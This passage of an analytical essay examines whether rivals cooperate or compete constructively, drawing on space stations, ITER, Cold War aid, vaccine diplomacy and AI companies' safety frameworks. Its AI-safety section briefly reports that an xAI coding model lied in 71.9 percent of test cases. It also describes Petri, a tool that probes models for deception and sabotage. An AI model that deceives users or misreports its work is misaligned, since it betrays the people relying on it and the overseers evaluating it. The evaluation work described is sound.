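In July 1975, an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. Earlier docking systems had an active half and a passive half. For this flight, engineers designed one in which either craft could take the active role, and each took a turn. This was useful for rescues, and it also meant that neither country had to be the junior partner. But the two countries had to build a new docking system and an extra module for a single mission. Nixon and the Soviet premier had agreed to the flight at the 1972 summit, when détente was at its height. Plans for further missions lapsed as détente faded, and in 1982 President Reagan let the cooperation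 agreement expire in protest at martial law in Poland.

The International Space Station has lasted much longer. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to save money and partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile governments. Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while American solar panels supply power to the Russian section. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most other contacts with Russia but kept the station going. It had little choice, because it had retired the space shuttle in 2011 and needed Russian rockets to carry its astronauts, at a price that eventually reached about $90 million a seat.

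By 2022 American companies could carry crews to the International Space Station, but its Russian and American segments still depended on each other. Less than five months after the invasion of Ukraine, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to fly each other's crews, and Russia later committed to staying until 2028. This mutual dependence evidently protected the project, but it did not restrain either government on Earth. The station is therefore good evidence that rivals can keep a joint project going, but not that the project makes them less dangerous.

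### Building alone

The Superconducting Super Collider was meant to restore American leadership in particle physics after CERN made two major discoveries in 1983. The US government chose a Texas site and a design, then hoped for about $1.7 billion from abroad, much of it from Japan, but received very little. Foreign governments had little reason to pay for a machine whose purpose was to put America ahead of them.

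In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted to keep the space station by a margin of one and, a day later, voted by a large margin to stop the Superconducting Super Collider. Congress cancelled the collider that October, after spending about $2 billion on it. Foreign partners probably helped the station survive, but so did its contracts across many states, and the collider's estimated cost had more than doubled. The hope of winning had discouraged American physicists from cooperating, but losing the contest led them to help CERN build its next machine, which found the Higgs boson in 2012.

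China was not part of the International Space Station, and since 2011 American law has stopped NASA from working directly with China without special approval. China finished its own station, Tiangong, in 2022. The Chinese government had approved a programme leading to a space station in 1992, before Russia joined the international one, so exclusion alone does not explain Tiangong. But exclusion gave China no reason to change its plans, and the owners of the two stations can now compare them.

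### Who gets the credit?

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how expensive sharing can be. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on little about weapons but endorsed joint research on fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. Design work started in 1988, a few months after the two leaders signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles, so ITER was a symbol of the thaw and can't have done much to produce it.

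The members were later deadlocked for about eighteen months over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while Russia and China supported France. In 2005 they settled on France. In return, Japan got the right to nominate the first director, a fifth of the staff posts while paying a tenth of the cost, extra contracts, and a research programme at home for which Europe paid half.

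A site is hard to share because only one country can have it, so the losers want compensation. CERN's founders considered four sites and settled on Geneva, in a small neutral country. The space station's partners had to compromise over its orbit. They tilted it so that Russian rockets could reach the station, although this reduced the load each American shuttle could carry.

Leadership posts are easier to divide, but choosing by nationality may rule out the best candidate, and managers who answer to different governments take longer to decide. CERN's first senior officers worked part-time from seven countries. Kowarski called this disruptive but thought they coped well. For years, ITER's director had little authority over the members' own agencies, which placed most of the contracts.

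A partner can also supply a component that is recognisably its own, such as Japan's Kibo laboratory or Canada's robotic arm on the space station. But everyone then has to wait for the slowest partner. Russia delivered the station's living quarters more than two years late, and the first long-term crew could not move in until they arrived. Parts from different manufacturers must also fit together. ITER's members divided the nine sections of its vacuum chamber between Europe and South Korea, and in 2022 engineers found that the edges of the first sections needed repair before welding. A single manufacturer might have made the same mistake, but there would have been less argument over who should fix it.

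Finally, members often want contracts in proportion to what they pay, a rule that the European Space Agency calls geographical return. Suppose a factory costs €20 million to set up and each part then costs €1 million. Making 60 parts in one factory costs €80 million, but making ten in each of six countries, with a factory in each, costs €180 million. Six of ITER's seven members made superconducting wire for the same set of magnets, partly because each wanted to learn how to make it. CERN avoids much of this duplication because its members contribute mainly money, in proportion to national income, and CERN does its own buying.

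In 2006 ITER's members hoped to start the reactor in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and the reactor won't use its full fusion fuel until 2039. Nobody had built such a machine before, so it would probably have been late anyway. Still, a project that takes this long is a poor way to calm a rivalry that may reach a crisis within a few years.

### A CERN for AI

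People use "CERN for AI" to mean very different plans. The LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* distinguishes three: a merger of the leading companies during a pause, a new public laboratory that would build its own models, and a research centre with no power over the companies.

Merging the rival projects would reduce the rivalry most. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes training the most advanced models in one international facility and restricting chip exports to countries that refuse inspection. In Gan's model, a single developer would be as willing to slow down as companies bound by a common rule, because it would have no rival to lose to. Safety is also a real superordinate goal, one that rivals can reach only together, because a company that slows down alone cannot stop the others from racing. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*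 (2026) quotes an interview at Davos in January 2026, in which the interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other big company agreed. He answered, "I think so", and said he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration at this stage.

But the companies can already build powerful models without one another, so they have less reason to join a shared project than CERN's members had. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who favours the idea, concedes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that it lacks a detailed plan that would suit companies and governments. The LessWrong post blames the egos of company heads who would not hold hands at a summit in Delhi.

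The comparison with CERN also fails in one important respect, because CERN's founders deliberately avoided the branch of physics with the most military value, whereas a joint AI laboratory would work on what governments and companies want to keep from each other. Publishing everything, as CERN does, would help anyone who wanted to misuse the results, but keeping secrets would lead members to fight over access to them. If the laboratory's models gave their owner a lasting advantage, the argument over where to build it would be far worse than the one over ITER's site.

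A new European laboratory is more realistic. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that competing in advanced AI costs too much for any single European government or company, which is close to the original case for CERN. The think tank's *Building CERN for AI* proposes starting with European countries and trusted partners such as Britain and Canada, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. The laboratory could benefit European science and give Europe more say. But it would leave out the main rivals, the United States and China, and its supporters want it partly to compete with them. In Gan's model, adding a company equal to the others puts more pressure on all of them to hurry. A laboratory well behind the leaders would add less pressure, but it would still operate alongside the race rather than replace it.

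In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025, but it mainly connects existing research centres. In Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's plans fall far short of CERN. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), professors Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens still call for a single centre.

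The leading American and Chinese developers have not agreed to merge, and no government has produced a plan to make them. The LessWrong post instead favors a treaty that sets limits on dangerous AI, followed by an agency to check compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for some kind of international oversight. The companies would give up much less under inspection than in a merger, because each could keep its own laboratory and go on trying to be first within the limits.

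## What happens when rivals compete to give?

Rivals can compete in generosity without first agreeing on a site, a director or a treaty. Each gives what it likes to whom it likes, and hopes onlookers will admire it more than its rival. If the gifts are useful, people outside the rivalry benefit. The best-known case comes from the Pacific coast of Canada, where one anthropologist thought competitive gift-giving had replaced war.

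### Fighting with property

The Kwakwaka'wakw, whom older books call the Kwakiutl, live on northern Vancouver Island and the mainland opposite. Their chiefs held feasts called potlatches, at which a host confirmed his right to a title by giving goods away in public. He could shame a rival by giving him more than the rival could return, or by burning blankets and oil so that the rival had to destroy as much or lose face.

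In *Fighting with Property* (1950), the American anthropologist Helen Codere argued that a "limitless pursuit" of prestige ran through Kwakiutl history, but that potlatching had replaced war and head-hunting as the way to win it. She noted that the Kwakiutl themselves spoke of "wars of property" instead of "wars with blood". At a feast in the 1890s, one speaker recalled the bloodshed of his youth and said, "Now we are fighting with our wealth." Codere also pointed to the growing size of the feasts, where the largest gifts rose from a few hundred blankets before 1849 to the equivalent of more than 30,000 in 1921.

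But the same speaker said that the white man had stopped the bloodshed. *Boas, les Kwagul et le potlatch* (Mauzé, 1986) dates the end of the wars to between 1860 and 1865, when the colonial government sent gunboats to protect settlers and traders. One of these, HMS *Clio*, shelled the village at Fort Rupert in December 1865, and a landing party burned the houses and canoes, according to the website *First Nations*.

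Mauzé has another explanation for the bigger feasts. Disease cut the population by about three-quarters between 1835 and 1885, which left more titles than nobles to hold them. Meanwhile, the fur trade and wages made some commoners rich enough to give feasts and claim a title. Hosts gave away factory-made blankets, and later sewing machines, phonographs and billiard tables. The feasts could have grown for these reasons even if nobody had been looking for a substitute for war.

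The order of events also makes it unlikely that the feasts ended the fighting. Trade enriched the Kwakiutl from 1849, when the Hudson's Bay Company built Fort Rupert. Yet *Kwakiutl in Fort Rupert*, a short history on the Kwakiutl nation's website, recounts that conflicts increased as the tribes gathered there, and that guns made the fighting bloodier. The chapter *Warfare* describes how villages of the neighbouring Bella Coola raided one another but kept the peace in winter, when members of hostile tribes could attend the dances as guests. Feasting and raiding had evidently coexisted for a long time.

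Canada banned the potlatch in 1885 and jailed about 20 people after a very large one in 1921. If the feasts had been keeping the peace, the wars might have resumed after the ban. They did not, but by then the police would have stopped them anyway.

Outside force ended the wars, and men then put enormous effort into winning honour through feasts. James would still have found something encouraging in this. Mauzé suggests, cautiously, that the feasts had become the only outlet for the tribes' aggression. But we don't need the drive-discharge model to explain the change. A warrior who killed an enemy could take his titles, so once the wars ended, people who still wanted titles could get them only through the feasts. Joseph Masco complains in *It Is a Strict Law That Bids Us Dance* (1995) that the many rival theories of the potlatch all underestimate the effect of colonisation. That seems a fair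 criticism of Codere's theory, at least when it is used as a guide for rivals whom no navy can disarm.

### Generosity in the laboratory

Psychologists call it competitive altruism when people try to outdo one another in generosity because it raises their status. In *Nice guys finish first*, Hardy and Van Vugt (2006) tested this with 66 students in groups of three. Each student received 100 pence and could keep it or put some into a group fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally within the group. Students got back only two-thirds of each penny they put in, so giving helped the group at the giver's expense.

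After the first round, half the groups saw what each member had given. In the second round, their members gave an average of 68 pence, and members of the other groups gave 57 pence. The most generous members earned less money than the others (146 pence against 166), but groups that could see the gifts chose the biggest giver as leader 82 percent of the time. Where gifts were secret, groups chose the biggest giver 36 percent of the time, about what chance would produce.

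In another of their experiments, 37 students watched four players whose moves a computer had in fact generated. The students gave the highest status to a player who had contributed all of their £5, ahead of one who had contributed £5 out of £10. When the students later had £5 to share with one of the players, they gave an average of £2.13 to the first, £1.52 to the second and £0.29 to a player who had contributed £1 out of £10.

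These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to turn ambition into generosity, but two experiments in the doctoral thesis *Nice Guys Finish First* (Hardy, 2007) are more worrying. In one, the group earned a bonus if its fund reached a target. Some students learned that the other members had already given enough, so anything they added would be wasted. They still gave 53 pence on average if the others would see it, compared with 21 pence if nobody would. Among students whose money was still needed, publicity made no clear difference. In the other experiment, some groups had a target they couldn't reach, and their most generous members gained more status than the most generous members of groups with a realistic target.

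The sums were tiny, and most participants were students who knew they probably wouldn't be paid what they earned. Still, people can apparently win admiration with a gift that helps nobody. So a donor who wants admiration has little reason to check whether a gift helps anyone, unless the audience checks too.

Generosity may also earn the wrong sort of status. The psychologist Robert Livingston, interviewed in Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last*, says it makes people look kind but "not so tough", which often puts them at a disadvantage in competitive settings. A government that wants its rival to fear it might therefore give aid without buying fewer missiles.

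### A dam and four steel plants

During the Cold War, the superpowers competed for the allegiance of newly independent countries, often with cheap loans. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered Egypt about $70 million towards a dam on the Nile at Aswan, and the World Bank planned to lend another $200 million. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had just bought arms from the Soviet bloc, and the Western governments hoped to stop him moving closer to it. When he kept dealing with both sides, the Americans withdrew the offer in July 1956.

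A week later, Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal and said he would use its revenue to build the dam. Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt in the autumn, and the Soviet premier hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. The invaders had other reasons for attacking Nasser, but the contest to fund the dam did not calm anyone, and the way it ended helped to start the war.

Egypt got its dam with a Soviet loan of roughly $325 million and the help of Soviet engineers. The dam was finished in 1970 and for some years supplied about half the country's electricity. It protects Egypt from floods and drought, although its reservoir displaced around 100,000 Nubians. The Soviet Union benefited less, because Nasser's successor expelled thousands of its military advisers in 1972.

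India handled the rival powers better, and built up its steel industry without having to join either side. In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to build a steel plant at Bhilai on credit at 2.5 percent interest. West German companies built a second plant at Rourkela and British companies a third at Durgapur, and all three were working by the early 1960s. India asked the United States to pay for a fourth, at Bokaro, but many members of Congress didn't want to finance a state-owned factory. India withdrew the request in 1963, and the Soviet Union took over the project.

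But a government's bargaining power doesn't always help its people. In *The Price of Aid* (2018), the historian David Engerman argues that Indian officials used foreign donors as allies in their disputes over economic policy, and that this weakened the country's ability to plan. Rival offers also make it harder for a donor to insist on reform, since the recipient can take the rival's offer instead.

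### Does aid work worse when donors want something?

Countries that receive a lot of political aid differ from other countries in many ways, so economists have looked for cases where a country's importance to donors changes more or less by accident. Ten seats on the United Nations Security Council rotate among ordinary members for two-year terms. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59 percent while it has a seat. Its need for aid presumably hasn't changed, so most of the extra money must be for its vote.

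Axel Dreher, Vera Eichenauer and Kai Gehring used these seats in 2018 to test whether political aid does less good. Aid that donors promised while a country was on the Council did significantly less for its economic growth than aid promised at other times. The same was true within Africa, where countries take turns for the seats fairly strictly, so the result probably doesn't only reflect which countries get elected.

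Political aid isn't always wasted, though. In an earlier study of World Bank projects, Dreher and other colleagues found that projects approved for Council members were no more likely than others to get a poor rating. The exception was projects in countries with heavy short-term debts, where the Bank may have been lending to keep a government afloat. A project can also meet its own goals without doing much for the economy as a whole, so the two studies don't really conflict. But neither measured competition between donors directly, and a country could trade its Council vote for aid even if there were only one donor.

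### Smallpox

The most successful gifts of the Cold War were probably those that helped to eradicate smallpox. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox at a meeting of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Minneapolis. The Soviet Union had recently returned to the WHO after several years' absence, and the United States was already paying for most of the organisation's campaign against malaria. The proposal gave the Soviets their own disease to campaign against. It was also needed, because smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in the 1960s and travellers kept carrying it back into countries that had eliminated it.

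Over two decades the Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine. The United States provided money and many of the specialists, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the campaign from 1966. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. The malaria campaign failed, and in 1969 the WHO gave up the goal of eradicating malaria worldwide.

The smallpox campaign kept donors' attention on what worked. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested batches of vaccine, so a country couldn't win credit with useless doses. The campaign measured progress by counting cases, which health workers went from village to village to check. The two superpowers also had different strengths, and each could look good without the other losing. It also helped that smallpox was easier to eradicate than malaria, since one vaccination protects a person for years and no mosquito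 carries the virus.

None of this made the military rivalry safer. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union, which had given away smallpox vaccine, went on to produce and stockpile the virus by the ton as a weapon. By his account, officials saw eradication as an opportunity, because a disease is more useful as a weapon once people have stopped vaccinating against it.

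### Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 gave donors an even bigger audience. In August 2021 China's president, Xi Jinping, said his country would try to supply the world with two billion vaccine doses that year. The Chinese government says it did so, although Bridge Consulting, a Beijing firm that tracked the shipments, counted fewer. By Bridge's figures, about one in seven of the doses China agreed to supply was a gift, and the rest were sales. The United States started later but gave its doses away. It promised at least 1.1 billion and delivered nearly 700 million, falling short partly because demand had dropped by the time many doses were ready.

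Other suppliers did worse. India gave and sold vaccine to its neighbours in early 2021, then stopped most exports when its own epidemic became severe. Russia promised far more of its Sputnik V vaccine than its factories could make. In July 2021 an Argentine official complained to Moscow about missing second doses, which left people half vaccinated. By then the deal had brought Russia months of publicity.

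The doses that did arrive seem to have earned some goodwill. Elena Barham and colleagues surveyed people in six Latin American countries and reported in 2023 that vaccinated people had more trust in the government of the country where they believed their vaccine was developed. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Terence Wood had earlier found that America's HIV treatment programme improved opinion of the United States in the countries it helped. Useful aid can win status, at least with the people who receive it.

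The rivals also tried to spoil each other's gifts. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had used hundreds of fake social media accounts to persuade Filipinos that China's vaccine was worthless or dangerous. The operation began in 2020, when China was blaming the United States for the virus, and lasted until the middle of 2021. By then only about two million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and the Chinese vaccine was the main one they could get. Shortages explain much of the low vaccination rate, and no one knows how many people the campaign discouraged from getting vaccinated. But the campaign resembles Tesser's word game, in which men gave harder clues to their friends when they thought the result mattered.

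### Chinese and American offers of AI

In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments published plans for AI within three days of each other. The American plan was called *Winning the Race*, and President Trump also issued an order to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, China proposed to help developing countries with infrastructure, training and open models, and its premier called for a new international organisation.

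China founded that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai a year later. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among its members. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Divided among roughly 130 developing countries, that is about eight places a year each, which would be useful to a small ministry but won't transform an economy.

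China's largest gift is probably its open models, which come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba rather than from the state. Anyone can download and run one for free, and nobody can take it back, so the recipient is less dependent than a customer who rents a model over the internet. But users still need chips, the companies could stop publishing new models, and Chinese models tend to avoid subjects that the government censors.

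Most of what the United States offers is for sale. By July 2026 companies had sent 78 proposals to its AI export programme, three times as many as officials expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages. Companies could apply for help with particular deals only from 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), so the programme has had almost no time to deliver anything. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) fear that it will approve deals that companies would have made without it.

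The biggest deals go to countries that can pay. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal covering tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips for one of the world's richest countries. The United States closed USAID, its main foreign aid agency, in July 2025, which left China with less competition in outright gifts.

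The February 2026 summit in New Delhi added mostly promises. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, but its commitments are voluntary. The American delegation also announced a Tech Corps, which would send volunteers with technical skills to help other countries use American AI.

| Offer | Gift or sale | Position in early December 2026 |
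|---|---|---|
| Chinese open models | Gift, from companies | Available to download now |
| Chinese training places | Gift | 5,000 promised over five years, starting in 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Membership | Founding agreement signed in July |
| American AI exports programme | Sale, with government help | 33 packages chosen; applications for particular deals just opened |
| American chips for Qatar | Sale | Exports agreed in November |
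| American Tech Corps | Gift | Announced in February |

### What have the recipients gained?

Some governments are already using the competition to their advantage, as India did in the 1950s. In November 2025, Kazakhstan announced a plan to buy up to $2 billion of American AI chips. The following July it became a founding member of the organisation in Shanghai, where its president praised China's leadership, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A country with minerals, energy or a useful vote can probably get better terms from each side by dealing with both. A poor country with none of these may get only a few training places and a free AI model that it doesn't have enough electricity to run.

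Buyers of American chips also depend on decisions in Washington. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on sales to data centres abroad and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The United States has security reasons for such rules, since chips in a foreign data centre can end up serving the rivals it wants to keep them from. Egypt could keep its dam after it expelled the Soviet advisers, but a hospital or ministry that has built its services on American chips can't easily switch if the rules change again.

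It is not yet possible to measure what any of these offers have done for health, schooling or incomes, partly because nobody is checking the results as laboratories and village searches did for smallpox. A government can announce thousands of training places and win praise the same day, whether or not the trainees ever use what they learn. An independent count of, say, patients correctly diagnosed using donated AI would make empty promises less attractive.

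Such a count would improve the gifts but might not weaken the race. David Fogel, the American official who announced the 78 proposals, called the export programme part of "a race America has to win". Foreign sales give companies money to build more capable models, and foreign users of free Chinese models find faults and develop applications that help Chinese developers compete. Both kinds of generosity are therefore more likely to support the race than to replace it. Training nurses to use an existing model would add much less to either side's capabilities, but it would also use far too little money and computing power to draw resources away from the race.

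## Do AI companies compete on safety?

A contest over safety might make developers build AI more carefully, which competing to give it away does not. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has built much of its strategy on such a contest, which it calls a race to the top. The idea is that if one developer gains by adopting a good safety practice, its rivals will have to copy or outdo it. Part of the gain is status, since no developer wants a reputation for recklessness.

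Customers could provide some of the pressure to compete on safety. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department stopped using Claude. Within days Claude was at the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Many people evidently liked a company that would lose a contract on principle. But within hours of the department's decision, OpenAI had announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks. The dispute was also about how a customer might use a model, which the public can follow much more easily than whether a developer has tested a model properly.

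Recruits may also push AI companies to compete on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that Anthropic had studied the inner workings of its models for years before the research had any commercial use. When new staff said this research had attracted them, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and other companies soon formed similar teams. This is Amodei's own account, and some of Anthropic's founders had done such research at OpenAI, so OpenAI would have known about it without hearing from job applicants.

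Regulators may write a careful company's safety practices into law, and rivals may copy a practice because another company has shown that it works. Safety frameworks are a good place to look for both effects, because we know when each company published one.

### Who copied whom?

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause development if it could not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

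| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, fuller version in August | 17 and 23 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | – |

OpenAI's quick response looks like imitation, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had helped devise the if-then approach and promoted it to the industry. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

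A deadline agreed with governments explains the timing of most other companies' frameworks better than a wish to keep up with Anthropic does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the following February. Google DeepMind had published its framework the week before the summit. Meta met the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft made up largely of placeholders and took six more months to finish it, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, and Mistral, a French one, also signed but still had no framework two years later.

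Most of the frameworks tie safeguards to thresholds of dangerous ability, and imitation helps to explain the similarity. Legislators have borrowed from the frameworks too. California and New York now require the biggest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to much the same. This is probably the theory's greatest success, because Anthropic's early example gave lawmakers something workable to copy. But a new framework is no longer much evidence of competition, since the company may simply be obeying the law.

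Companies don't always keep to their frameworks. Gallagher describes how xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the rule didn't apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49 percent. Anthropic wrote a second, less detailed framework to satisfy California's law and left its more detailed promises in the voluntary one. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was reportedly taking in nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every half hour.

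### The promise to pause

When Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its policy in February, it also assessed how well its theory had worked. It said that the old rules had pushed its staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and that governments had drawn on them.

Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. But nobody could be certain when a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that it is high either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The American government had become more interested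 in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable on its own to meet the strictest standards, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic therefore dropped the commitment to pause. It now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It still says it will delay a dangerous model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

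Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, thinks the old promise was harmful. He argues that Anthropic could have had to make a ruinous halt if a model crossed a threshold, which created "an enormous amount of pressure", in words Gallagher quotes, to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky does not believe that staff gave in to this pressure. He also argues that companies know too little about future models to bind themselves wisely, and that if one company paused alone on ambiguous evidence, it would look like a false alarm. He says he never saw a unilateral pause as a main purpose of these policies, though he accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression it had bound itself.

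Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research centre GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to agree with much of this defence. They point out that the promise always had an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, and in the second it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They would rather Anthropic admitted its limits than left in place a promise it would not honour. But they also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because it no longer has a promise that would damage its reputation if broken.

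This seriously weakens the race to the top, which works only if companies have something to lose by being careless. A company risks much less of its standing on a vague goal than on a clear promise, because outsiders can't easily tell when it has failed to meet a vague goal.

The new policy does create a small race to the top, because Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better and costs about the same. If every developer promised this, one company's improvement would soon spread to the others. But some company would have to adopt each safeguard first, and the promise doesn't cover safeguards that cost much more. It therefore wouldn't cover a long pause while rivals carried on, which would be one of the most expensive safeguards.

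Companies can also follow one another in weakening their safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own pause pledges by July. One expert on its panel said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". But the order of events does not clearly show that the others followed Anthropic. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. This was ten months before Anthropic's revision but six months after Anthropic had broadened its own escape clause. The companies may have copied each other, or they may all have felt the same pressure from the race, as Gan's model would predict.

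### The company that stays behind

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepts that competition leads developers to fix faults that annoy customers. But he objects that pressure to become safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts dangerously. He thinks a race to the top has to come with rules that raise the minimum standard for everyone.

Suppose three developers run independent risks of causing a disaster in a given year: 2 percent each for two careful ones and 10 percent for a reckless one. The chance of at least one disaster is 13.6 percent. If the two careful developers compete on safety and halve their risks, that chance falls only to 11.8 percent. If they change nothing and the reckless developer cuts its risk to 2 percent, it falls to 5.9 percent. These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever one company causes most of the danger. A contest for first place gives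 that company little reason to change if it has no hope of winning.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, is more optimistic. He argues that the pressure to release better models has also rewarded companies for making models behave as intended. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A second model then scores the tested model's behaviour. Scores for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved substantially during 2025. Rinehart thinks we learn how to be safe mostly by trial and correction, so he considers a score that engineers can work to improve more useful than a general warning of doom.

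The market plausibly rewards some kinds of alignment, because a model that ignores instructions or lies about finishing its work is a bad product. But Rinehart acknowledges that xAI was "a different story altogether", although it sold models in the same market. If competition caused the improvement at other companies, it is unclear why it didn't do the same at xAI. Better Petri scores also show only that models behave better in Petri's tests. Customers notice everyday faults, but they may not see a rare failure until it causes a disaster.

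### How a company gets a C+

Most customers can't judge a developer's safety for themselves, so a race to the top needs somebody to rate the developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has published four editions of its safety index since 2024. The latest covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release and whether staff can safely report problems.

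The institute collects public documents and sends each company a questionnaire. Seven independent experts then grade the companies in six areas, although not every expert grades every area. The experts judge the companies against fixed standards, not against one another, and each expert decides how much each indicator matters. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six results.

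| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D | F | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
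| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The scores in brackets are out of 4.3. Small differences mean little. OpenAI's latest fall from C+ to C, for example, came from a 0.03 drop in its score, which crossed the grade boundary at 2.3.

The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None scored above C− (the scorecard itself shows none above D+). The panel thought even the three leaders had no explicit strategy, and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

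The grades partly measure how much companies disclose, because the institute can't check most of what they report or see what they keep private. The panel may also be stricter than others would be. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of its members are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, and that open models are a check on the power of a few large developers. Mistral may be right, but it is also asking the judges to count what it does well, as the children with the garden did in Lemaine's experiment.

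In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which ranks Anthropic first in its safety index.

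Tegmark's view is consistent with the index. First place is a positional good, so a company can hold it by being slightly more careful than the next one, however dangerous both are. But the organisers singled out the company with the best grade, even though xAI has an F. If a company that claims to be careful gets more criticism than one that never tried, others may decide that first place isn't worth having.

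### Did anybody improve because of a grade?

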